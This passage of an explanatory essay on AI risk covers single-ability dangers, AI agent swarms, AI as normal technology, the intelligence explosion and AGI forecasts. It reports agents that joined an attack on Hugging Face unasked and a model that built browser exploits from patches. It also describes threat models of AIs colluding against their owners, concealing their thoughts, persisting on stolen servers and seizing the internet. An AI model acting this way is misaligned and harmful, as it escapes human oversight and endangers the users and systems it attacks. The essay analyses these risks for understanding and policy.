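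The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the AIs cooperate. Karnofsky argued that a balance of power among companies and governments would not protect people if their AIs sided with one another. That is true, but if the AIs stayed loyal to rival owners, most of them would be available to defend people against the rest. The behavior of the agents at OpenAI in 2026 gives some support to both possibilities, since many joined an attack unasked while others refused. Karnofsky's calculation is good evidence that a population of human-level AIs could be large enough to be dangerous, but he did not intend it to estimate how likely such a population is to turn on people.

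### Danger from one ability at a time

A system can do harm in one field with far less ability than Karnofsky's copies, which match people at every kind of remote work.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test of GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download. The model built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, which has over 200 million users, for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users. A patch shows where a weakness was, so anyone who reads it quickly enough can attack people who don't have it yet. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open-weight models are only six to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking.

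A model could hack this well and still be unable to manage a project lasting more than a couple of days, which is one of the weaknesses on Todd's list. An employer might reasonably decide against using it as a worker, but a browser's users would still have to worry about its hacking.

Amodei expects the dangers to arrive one after another. He called the cyber risks of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview "very real" and thought that biological risks might soon follow, with serious risks from AI acting autonomously perhaps not far behind. This order is plausible because misuse requires less ability from the AI. A criminal who uses AI to find a security hole can choose the target, deal with suspicious people and launder the money himself, so the AI needs only the skill he lacks. An AI acting against everyone's wishes has no such help unless it can recruit someone, so it must make up for its own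 weaknesses. Uneven ability therefore hastens misuse much more than it hastens a lasting loss of control.

### The swarm that might take over the internet

Amodei's most specific warning is about AI agents hacking without a human attacker. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September 2026 call for a slowdown, he feared that a more capable version of the group of agents that attacked Hugging Face might be able to seize the whole internet within a year, and perhaps within six months. Such agents might do this with a "persistent botnet", a lasting network of hijacked computers under an attacker's control, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage (quoted in Franzen, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'*, 2026).

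Roughly 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack. Amodei's description of them as a "fanatically devoted collective" exaggerates their unity, since many argued or declined to join. But some agents risked their own test scores to run experiments that might help the group, and a more skilled group with the same habits could do more harm.

Sabin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that security experts disagreed about the warning. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel thought persistent swarms of agents could already cause many billions of dollars in damage, because they would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. Numa Dhamani of iVerify thought taking over the whole internet was nearly impossible, since it runs on so many different networks and technologies, and asked what "take over" would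 mean in practice. Their views may be compatible, since a swarm could do enormous damage while controlling only a small part of the internet.

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, raised the more interesting objection that an AI swarm has "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". A traditional botnet costs its owner very little because it runs on hijacked machines. An AI swarm also needs models and the computing power to run them. If it uses a commercial model, the company providing the model can notice and cut it off. If it uses an open one, someone has to pay for the chips.

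Cutting off the agents would be less effective if they had already written ordinary malicious software and left it running. Researchers at the security firm Calif used AI models to help build a worm that could take over WeChat accounts and spread to the victims' contacts without anyone clicking on anything. Such a worm doesn't need a model on each victim's phone. Cutting off the agents would stop them from improving it or adapting it to new defences, but wouldn't remove it. Lee's point is therefore a strong objection to the idea of a swarm that runs a model on every computer it controls, but a weaker objection to the damage Amodei predicted.

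### Ability and power in "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think even very capable AI can remain under human control. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish a system's ability from its power, meaning its capacity to change its environment. Developers create the ability, but the system's power depends largely on what other people let it access. For example, a program that is excellent at planning bus routes cannot redirect any buses until a city gives it control over them.

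They also expect society to hand over such control slowly. Companies have to turn a new method into useful products, and then organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because their owners had to rearrange whole buildings around them. Where mistakes can kill people, as in medicine, regulation slows adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system would have to prove itself in less important tasks before people trusted it with critical ones. So the danger depends on how much control people have given up, and neither step 4's human-like mind nor a high test score marks its start.

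There is some evidence for a delay between ability and harm. Epoch AI and the company Ipsos polled US adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident since the launch of Claude Fable 5. This is reassuring but limited, because three months is a short time, Fable 5 had filters against hacking, and people may not know that someone has stolen their data from a company they use.

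Adoption can be quick when nobody has to approve it. The share of mathematics preprints that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. This is partly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, since a mathematician can try a model in an afternoon, while a hospital has to worry about patients and lawsuits. But criminals are more like the mathematician, because they don't need approval either. Sabin reports that Anthropic saw malicious users switch to open models after running into its safeguards.

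Hacking also weakens the distinction between ability and power, because a system that is good enough at breaking into computers can get access that nobody gave it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend defences such as giving each program as little access as possible and monitoring what it does. These stop many attacks, but they work only if people set them up, and the tests of 2026 went wrong largely because people had removed protections or configured them badly.

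In a 2025 reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued that individuals were already adopting AI faster than the slow picture allows. In a later joint essay with members of that group, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that a strong form of AGI would not be a normal technology if developers built and deployed it in the near future. That is a large concession to step 4, although Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a system will arrive soon.

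### The intelligence explosion

Some people who fear AI also think the worst danger comes after human level, but only just after it. Designing machines is mental work, so a machine that surpassed people at it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. This is one way human-level AI could lead to superintelligence. The mathematician I. J. Good called it an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, in a passage that Krakovna (2015) quotes in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*.

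Whether the process speeds up depends on how fast research speed grows compared with the work each improvement takes. Suppose the first human-level system takes 12 months to design its successor. Each new generation does research twice as fast as the last, but each improvement takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before. Every generation then takes three-quarters as long as the previous one. Even an endless series would fit into 12 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 48 months, although physical limits would end it first. If each improvement instead took 2.5 times as much work as the one before, every generation would take 25% longer than the last, and progress would slow down.

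Nobody knows how quickly human-level AI would lead to superintelligence. In *The Problem*, an introduction to MIRI's views, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect systems with human-level generality to get there quickly. They cite the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. But Go is unusually favourable to fast progress, because a program can play millions of games against itself and gets each result immediately. An AI researcher may have to wait weeks for an experiment to finish, on computers that other experiments also need.

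There are signs of faster progress. In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI might be only one to two years from building its next generation autonomously. Epoch AI found in October that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had been doubling roughly every month. According to Bogaart and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's capabilities index in November. That was 11.5 points above the top score in June, almost as large a rise as in the ten months before. The start of an intelligence explosion would look like this, but so would one or two unusually good models, or higher spending on chips.

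Krakovna, a machine-learning researcher, thought an intelligence explosion fairly likely but said she would expect general AI to threaten humanity's existence even if one were impossible. She argued that an AI might understand human values perfectly and still not be moved by them, just as people understand what evolution selected them for yet eat sugar for pleasure. Her other reasons were more practical. A general AI with internet access could copy itself onto thousands of computers, and researchers would be tempted to skip inconvenient precautions against this. Governments and universities react so slowly that they might fail to keep up even if AI took years to pass human level.

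Karnofsky's scenario also doesn't require an intelligence explosion, because the human-level AI copies get their advantage from their numbers. An explosion would mainly shorten the time people have to respond, and it could give AI abilities that no number of human-level copies would have.

### Irving's four skills

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, has set out which abilities a superintelligence would need to kill everyone. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. He does not claim that this number is precise, and uses it to express how many basic disputes remain open. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of his essay, gives the four skills:

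- hacking, so that the AI could take over computer systems and move between them;
- persuasion, so that it could manipulate people into acting for it;
- concealing its thoughts from people;
- planning and coordination between agents, so that many could achieve more together.

Irving thinks these are very close to the skills that AI companies train for deliberately. Customers want hacking for security testing and coordination for large projects. Companies generally want to be able to read a model's reasoning, but Irving says concealment is increasingly common in the most capable models.

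The list is quite different from the one Rodney Brooks drew up in 2014. Brooks thought a malevolent machine would need dexterous hands or other tools, but an AI with Irving's second skill could get people to do the physical work. Irving also leaves out sentience. He treats the AI's motivations separately from its abilities, so a system with all four skills might still have no reason to harm anyone.

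It is less clear how good an AI would have to be at these four skills. A large intelligence agency employs people with all of them and still could not easily kill everyone. The agents in the 2026 incidents showed crude versions of most of the skills but failed to persuade one software maintainer. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will ever be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, an AI would find it harder to recruit the helpers that Irving and Karnofsky have in mind.

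### Evidence that would separate these views

If danger comes from single abilities, harm should rise with skill in a particular field even while general ability lags. For hacking, repeated polls like Epoch AI's, insurance claims and companies' reports of break-ins could show this. If attacks rose seriously after open models reached a new level of hacking skill, while those models still failed at office work, that would be strong evidence that danger can start well before human level. Several more generations of skilled hacking models without such a rise would be evidence against this.

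Karnofsky's view would gain support if thousands of agents, without people organising them, could finish work that a few dozen could not, and if agents belonging to different companies cooperated against their owners' instructions. An agent that kept itself running for months on servers it had rented or stolen would be even more worrying. If extra agents mostly repeated one another's work or got in the way, a population of hundreds of millions would be much less powerful than its size suggests.

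Narayanan and Kapoor would have the better case if powerful models existed for years while hospitals, banks and governments still gave them little control. One way to check is to compare AI companies' revenue with the revenue their spending on chips could support. Li and Bye estimate that the companies' yearly revenue would reach roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if its recent fivefold annual growth continued. They estimate that the chips could support $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion, even if only a fifth of the computing served paying customers. A large surplus of idle agents would suggest that organisations adopt AI slowly, but it would also leave a lot of computing available to anyone who could steal it.

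The most useful measurement of an intelligence explosion would be how long each improvement takes as AI does more of the research. It would need to account for spending, since a company that buys three times as many chips may progress faster without any help from its models. If people's share of the work fell towards zero and equally large improvements kept coming at shorter intervals on a fixed number of chips, it would be very hard to argue that human level was a natural stopping point.

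## When human-level AI is expected and how earlier forecasts fared

Forecasts of human-level AI are almost as old as computers. In 1950 Turing predicted that by 2000 machines would fool judges in about 30% of text conversations. Machines reached that rate, but only after 2000.

### Ninety-five dated predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied a collection of predictions going back to 1950. Ninety-five of them gave a date for a machine with roughly human mental abilities. Armstrong converted each of these to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

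Armstrong and Sotala expected to find poor forecasting. Experts tend to judge well when they soon learn whether they were right, but someone who predicts human-level AI for 2040 may not find out for decades. The difficulty of forecasting also depends on the kind of work that remains. Managers can roughly estimate how long a video game will take to make, because most of the work is what Armstrong and Sotala call "grind", but nobody can say when someone will come up with a missing idea. One of their examples of work that needs a new idea was proving the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about prime numbers.

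The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. About a third of the predictions (34 of 95) placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the forecast was made. Bostrom, whom MIRI quotes, thought two decades was a "sweet spot", near enough to get attention and far enough off that the forecaster's career might be over by then. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for a rival theory, that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths because they hope it will save them. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

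Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that Armstrong and Sotala's most striking finding, that experts and non-experts gave much the same dates, came from misreading a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert, but it had one for how each forecaster had reached the date, and one possible entry was "expert authority". Armstrong and Sotala had apparently treated the 62 predictions with that entry as the experts' and the other 33 as the non-experts'. As a result, five people, including Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by the kind of person who had made them.

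| Forecasters | Predicted AI in 10–25 years (%) | Predicted AI in more than 75 years (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54 | 8 |
| Other AI researchers | 27 | 23 |
| Futurists | 47 | 20 |
| Others | 13 | 50 |
| All | 36 | 22 |

AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to give a date 10 to 25 years away, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. The difference may only mean that people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, lists that as a plausible source of bias, along with the tendency of optimistic predictions to get published. It still considers AI predictions "potentially fairly informative".

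### Whether ignorance is a reason to relax

Brooks used the study in his 2014 essay, two years before Grace found the error. He concluded that "no one knows, they just guess" and that most predictions so far had been wrong, and he told everybody to relax. The claim that most predictions had been wrong was too strong even then, because only 15 of the 95 had failed by 2012 and most of the rest gave dates that had not yet arrived.

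Kaj Sotala replied in a comment on the essay, which MIRI reprinted. He found it curious that Brooks said everyone was guessing and then, in the next paragraph, confidently said human-level AI was too far away to worry about. Sotala thought the study gave people reason to be less confident about both early and late dates.

MIRI added a comparison with aviation. An educated person in 1850 knew of many failed attempts to fly and could reasonably have doubted that anyone would succeed within 60 years, though the Wright brothers did in 1903. But the same person had no good grounds for saying flight was centuries away, because that would have required a good theory of how flight works.

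Sotala is right about the logic, because a long run of premature predictions is a reason to add some years to the next one but gives no basis for choosing between ten and three hundred. Brooks separately argued for "centuries" by listing the hard innovations that a malevolent machine would need. That argument depends on his judgement of how hard they are, so his later forecasts are worth following.

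### Brooks's own dates

Brooks (2017) was less specific, writing that AGI was "far, far further away" than many other pundits said. As evidence, he wrote that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. This was reasonable at the time, but it quickly became outdated. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could do many software tasks that take skilled people more than a working day.

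In 2018 the writer Martin Ford asked prominent people in AI when human-level AI would arrive. Packt, which published Ford's book, lists the 18 answers. They range from the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2029 to Brooks's 2200, with an average of 2099. In *AGI Has Been Delayed*, published in May 2019, Brooks wrote that he wished he had said 2300.

That month, Brooks argued that AGI can't arrive before cars that drive themselves anywhere, because a machine with all of a person's abilities could drive. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, thought driverless cars would join the roads gradually over 30 to 50 years. Brooks concluded that AGI must be at least that far away, and probably much further.

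The first step is sound, but Urmson's figure doesn't support the conclusion well. Urmson was describing how long driverless cars would take to spread, which could happen decades after the technology worked. The estimate also assumed ordinary progress. If someone built AGI in 2035, it could presumably drive, so full self-driving would arrive in 2035 too.

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated forecasts about cars, robots, AI and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that they had held up well and that overall he had been "a little too optimistic". For example, he had thought that as early as 2025 a laboratory might demonstrate a robot carrying a parcel from a van to inside a front door, but none had. He had also predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive between 2023 and 2027 and would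 build on papers already published when he made the forecast. Large language models fit that description, though he admits he had no idea it would be them.

Brooks's latest update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from the summer of 2026, gives no date for AGI. In the closest entries, he still expects no robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, and none that understands people as a six-year-old does before 2050.

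This is a good record for a sceptic, but it only weakly supports "centuries". Many of the forecasts say that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, so they come true even if it never happens. His successes are also mostly about machines that have to move around in a messy world, which human-level AI doesn't have to do. His 2017 comparison about mental work has held up worst.

### What AI researchers have said in surveys

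In a 2013 survey, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked when AI would match a typical person's performance in most human professions. According to MIRI, the median answers from the most-cited AI authors were a 10% chance by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that only 29 of the survey's 170 respondents were among the 100 most-cited authors, and that AGI researchers had been the most eager to reply.

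Bostrom thought these experts gave too little weight to late arrival dates. The first of their dates has now passed, and AI could not do the work of most professions in 2024. That doesn't count against their forecast, since they had put the chance of human-level AI by then at one in ten.

A larger series of surveys began in 2016 with replies from 352 researchers who had published at two leading conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third survey, which questioned 2,778 researchers in late 2023. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without human help. The combined answers gave this a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in 2022 and by 2047 in 2023. Thirteen years of that fourteen-year shift came in the final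 year, just after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The researchers' forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys both asked about the same 32 tasks, and the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average. It's hard to see how the date for AI doing every task could move thirteen years when the dates for individual tasks hardly moved, unless answers to the broad question partly reflected the mood of the time.

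Some of the task forecasts have already proved too pessimistic about AI progress. Of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey, researchers expected the longest wait for solving long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. They thought it would take 27 years, ten years longer than they gave a robot to install the electrical wiring in a new house. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, arrived in November 2026. The forecast left some chance of an early success, so a single surprise doesn't refute it, but it is a bad sign that the researchers put this task last.

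### Two questions with answers 69 years apart

The 2023 survey also asked about "full automation of labor", meaning that for every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave this a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task.

Those dates are very hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better than people can also do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported a similar gap in the 2016 survey, which put full automation 122 years away, far later than the date for tasks.

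Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason, but they offer several possibilities:

- Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- People who answered the question about occupations first had to date the automation of four particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and to name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about real jobs may have made automation seem harder.
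- They may have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as involving physical work.
- They may have estimated when employers would actually use the machines, though the question told them to consider only what was feasible.

The explanation about physical work is weaker than it looks. When people named a job likely to be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, so they were evidently not thinking mainly of physical work. The second explanation seems more likely, because most people can picture a surgeon's day, with all its complications, much more easily than "every task".

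Even the format of the question made a large difference. Grace and colleagues asked half of the researchers in which year the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 50%, and their answers implied a wait of 17 years. They asked the other half how likely it was within certain numbers of years, such as 10, 20 and 50, and those answers implied 34 years. Grace and colleagues gave both halves equal weight in the published date of 2047. Nobody knows which format produces better forecasts.

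### Forecasts in 2026

The most careful recent survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute questioned its standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in April and May. Superforecasters are people with excellent records at predicting world events. Most of the panel's superforecasters had finished a year in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

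The institute set a demanding standard for AGI. A system that anyone can buy must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost at most five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

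News reports can easily drop the words "assuming that it does", and dropping them overstates the forecast. Someone who held all of the experts' median views would give AGI only a 40% chance by 2050 (80% of 50%) and a 50% chance by about 2057.

The question asks when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does. Some academics think AI has already reached human level, and others may still deny it long after a system meets the institute's standard. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, an earlier post about the panel, found an error involving a similar question, which asked people to predict other people's judgements, and the institute revised its report.

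The panel also made a short-term forecast about the length of software tasks that AI can complete. At the start of the survey, the best model could do tasks that take people an hour and a half, with 80% reliability. (METR's figure of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 is for 50% reliability, which is much easier.) The median expert thought the record would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, eight months later, and the median superforecaster said 3.5. On May 8, less than three weeks into the survey, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, more than double the record at the start.

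*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project pushed their dates for AGI later during 2025, then brought them forward in 2026. It also reports that every forecaster it follows who changed a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Repeated changes of direction can be reasonable, since new models are evidence, but they suggest that nobody should rely heavily on the latest revision.

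People close to the industry often give dates for something narrower than AGI. In January 2026, Amodei estimated that AI that builds its next generation by itself was one to two years away. The AI Futures Project forecasts when what it calls an Automated Coder will arrive. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) defines this as a system good enough that a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. Such a system could still be poor at most other jobs.

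Anthropic has also surveyed its own staff. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report that 91% of the staff who responded, but only 39% of US adults, expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, surveyed in August.

### How much of the disagreement comes from the definition

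The dates in the table, except in the last two rows, are those by which the respondents gave each milestone a 50% chance of being reached.

| Milestone | Who answered, and when | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do most professions as well as a typical person | 29 of the most-cited AI authors, 2013 | 2050 |
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 1,714 AI authors, 2023 | 2047 |
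| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 774 AI authors, 2023 | 2116 |
| AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Forecasting Research Institute's panel, 2026 | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047 (if it happens before 2100) |
| AI does eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability | The same panel, 2026 | Experts 2030, superforecasters 2028, public 2037 |
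| AI can make a Nobel-level discovery | Anthropic staff and US adults, 2026 | By 2030, according to 91% of staff and 39% of adults |
| A robot understands people as a six-year-old does | Brooks, 2018 and again in 2026 | Not before 2050 |

Specialists' forecasts depend far more on which milestone they are asked about than on who is asked. The institute's experts expect AI to handle eight-hour software tasks 20 years before AGI, while the experts and the superforecasters differ by only two or three years on either date. In the 2023 survey, asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the forecast by 69 years. Two people who say "2030" and "2050" may therefore agree about how AI will develop but have different milestones in mind.

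Matching dates can also mislead. Experts surveyed in 2013 and 2026 both said 2050, but the first group meant ordinary competence in most professions, while the second meant beating the top tenth of professionals in every desk job, so the later group is much more optimistic about progress. Bostrom observed that the expected date used to recede by one year every year, keeping AI about two decades away, but this stopped being true of the surveys. On the question about every task, which kept the same wording, respondents expected human-level AI in 45 years in 2016 and in 24 years in 2023.

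Definitions explain less of the gap between Anthropic's staff and the public, though they explain some of it because part of the survey asked people about their own jobs. More than half of the staff think that by 2030 AI will be able to do at least four-fifths of their current work. Only 5% of US workers say the same, but a programmer and a nurse are answering about very different jobs. The question about a Nobel-level discovery was the same for everyone. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about how fast it would improve.

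Staff at an AI company are worth listening to because they see new models early and use them heavily. Their answers also call for caution, since they chose to work there and many of them would gain if the optimistic forecasts came true. The question may be settled before 2030. Both groups answered it in August, three months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians would call a Nobel-level discovery if their subject had a Nobel Prize.

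## When to start preparing for a danger that has not arrived

Many forecasters still put human-level AI decades away, so it can seem obvious that preparations should wait. Andrew Ng drew this conclusion when he compared the danger to overpopulation on Mars, arguing that the problem was far off and that nobody could do useful work on it.

### Russell's replies to the Mars comparison

Stuart Russell answered the first reason with an asteroid analogy. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, people would start a worldwide emergency project at once rather than wait until 2068, because nobody could say in advance how long a solution would take. Russell concluded that the right time to worry depends on how long people need to prepare as well as on when the problem will occur.

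Russell thought Mars was a misleading comparison for AI. Nobody is trying to move billions of people there, whereas companies and governments already put huge resources into making AI more capable. He suggested comparing AI development to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe, drink or eat on arrival.

The asteroid is an easy case, because astronomers would know its path and its date and nobody would doubt the damage. It shows that distance alone is no reason to wait, but it does not answer Ng's second reason, since an emergency project needs something useful to do. The revised Mars comparison answers that reason better, because engineers know what people breathe and can design an air supply before anyone leaves. AI researchers may not know as much about the machines they will have to control.

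People who confuse the two reasons tend to argue about different questions. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, argued that superhuman AI was no threat to humanity, citing survey evidence that experts did not expect it any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Russell replied that Nick Bostrom's case for concern had never assumed it was close. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) argues that Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important the problem was and how much anyone could do about it yet.

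### The latest safe start

Russell's point about timing amounts to a subtraction:

latest safe start = arrival date − lead time

If a danger will arrive in 2050 and preparation takes 10 years, people must start by 2040. If preparation takes 30 years, they should have started by 2020.

The arrival date in this calculation is the date of the danger, which may differ from the date of human-level AI. *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, uses the date of "transformative AI", meaning AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The notes to his later interview with Robert Wiblin describe this point as the deadline for alignment. Ord's median date is 2038, but his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years, so subtracting a lead time from 2038 would give a misleadingly exact start date.

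When the date of a danger is uncertain, it is useful to ask how likely the danger is to arrive before people are ready. Suppose it has a 30% chance of arriving within 10 years and a 60% chance of arriving within 25 years, and that preparation takes 10 years. If people start now, they will finish in year 10, with a 30% risk that the danger arrives first. If they start in 15 years, they will finish in year 25, and the risk will be 60%.

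The table varies the lead time. It assumes that the chance of arrival rises evenly between the dates given above.

| Lead time | Risk if people start now | Risk if they start in 5 years | Risk if they start in 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| 10 years | 30% | 40% | 60% |
| 20 years | 50% | 60% | More than 60% |

Waiting can add more risk when preparation is quick than when it is slow. In this example, a five-year delay adds 20 percentage points to the risk if preparation takes 5 years, but only 10 points if it takes longer. This is because the danger is most likely to arrive between years 5 and 10, and five-year preparation started immediately would be ready just before then.

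Shortening the time needed to prepare can help as much as starting earlier. If preparation took 5 years instead of 10, starting now would carry a risk of 10% instead of 30%. Training specialists, or agreeing in advance who may order a company to stop, could save years even if nobody yet knows how to solve the main technical problem.

The calculations are too simple because they count preparation as all or nothing, when a half-finished defence may still prevent some of the harm. They also require knowing the lead time, which nobody does. MIRI judged, without measuring, that making such a system safe would take longer than making it work.

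Ord warns policymakers against choosing whichever credible date suits them when the date is uncertain. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't erupt just because experts also find that credible. Ord also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to go away, because he thinks it probably won't until it is too late for anything but a rushed and clumsy response.

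Ord applies similar arithmetic to his own work. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, counting the time to write, publish and read it. He thinks there is about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives in that time, so a new book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. This discount is much smaller than people expect when they hear that AI may transform the world soon, and it suggests that long projects are often still worth starting.

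The subtraction also helps with a dispute about urgency. In May 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) objected that global priorities should be urgent as well as important, citing the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. It added that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once.

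A danger 20 years away is already urgent if preparing for it takes 20 years. The sensible response is then to start preparing, which may not require shutting every data centre the same day. The objection that a danger is urgent only if it will arrive soon is fairer as a point about which dangers to address first. Delaying the response to a pandemic that is killing people now will certainly lead to more deaths, while delaying preparation for AI by a year may turn out to do no harm.

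### Early work may aim at the wrong target

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), Ord made a case for delaying some of the work. (Existential risks are risks of human extinction or another disaster from which humanity could never recover.) He argued that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see its form, its likelihood and the best way to deal with it. A researcher might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer, then learn that another danger was worse, that regulation would have done more good, or that mainstream AI researchers were going to solve the problem anyway. Better tools might also make the same work easier later. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

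Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* similarly argues that the unknowns grow exponentially as people forecast further ahead, which makes planning around distant forecasts impractical.

Events since 2014 partly support this. The leading systems of that time labelled photographs and played Atari games, and Ord notes in his 2026 essay that there were no large language models even nine years earlier. A safety method designed in detail for an Atari-playing system would probably do little for a coding agent. But Russell's 2014 warning about incomplete objectives still applies to the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so general work on the problem seems to have stayed more useful than specific work would have.

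In the worked example, a ten-year project has a 70% chance of finishing in time if it starts now and a 40% chance if it starts in 15 years. As a rough guide, waiting is therefore better if the same effort would be more than 1.75 times as useful later (70 ÷ 40). Ord's factor of ten is far above that. On these numbers, a donor who cared only about specific technical research should save the money and spend it in 2041.

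That is a good argument for delay, but it applies mainly to resources that people can save, such as money. A researcher who ignores the problem this year can't make up for it by doing two years of work in a later year. The donor will also need trained researchers in 2041, and someone has to train them before then. Ord's factor of ten was a guess about a danger that he then thought was mostly 25 to 35 years away.

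Ord did not conclude that people should leave the matter alone until later. He listed four kinds of benefit that work brings only, or mostly, if it happens early:

- Changing course matters more the sooner it happens, if people are heading in the wrong direction.
- Skills, influence and well-run organisations go on paying off for as long as they last.
- Growth compounds. Ord thought an hour spent early on recruiting others could easily produce a hundred hours of work later.
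- Some work has to happen in sequence, as the builders of a skyscraper must finish one storey before they start the next.

The last of these sets a minimum lead time. If a solution needs five rounds of research, each building on the one before and taking two years, it will take ten years however many people work on it. Ord was least certain about this benefit, because his examples from business suggested delays of a couple of years at most. He also allowed for some specific research early on, to find out whether a risk is credible and to earn the subject academic respect.

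In 2014 he therefore advised building up people, money and knowledge of the problem first, and leaving most of the specialised research for later decades. This answers Ng's question about what anyone could productively do. It also suits anyone who accepts Noema's point about the unknowns, since money and trained people remain useful even if the forecast is wrong.

The same reasoning had led Ord to somewhat different advice by 2026. He thinks AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, which makes direct work on them especially valuable now. He wants governments, civil society and academics to do more to guard against human-level AI arriving early. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk are planning too much around an early arrival and neglecting projects that take five years or more to produce results.

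### Agar's expectation of a solution

In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016) gave another reason not to worry about a danger that nobody yet knows how to prevent. He was replying to Bostrom's proposal to delay human-level AI until researchers know how to control it. Agar accepted that nobody had a solution, but he distinguished unsolved problems that people can rationally expect to solve from those that they can't.

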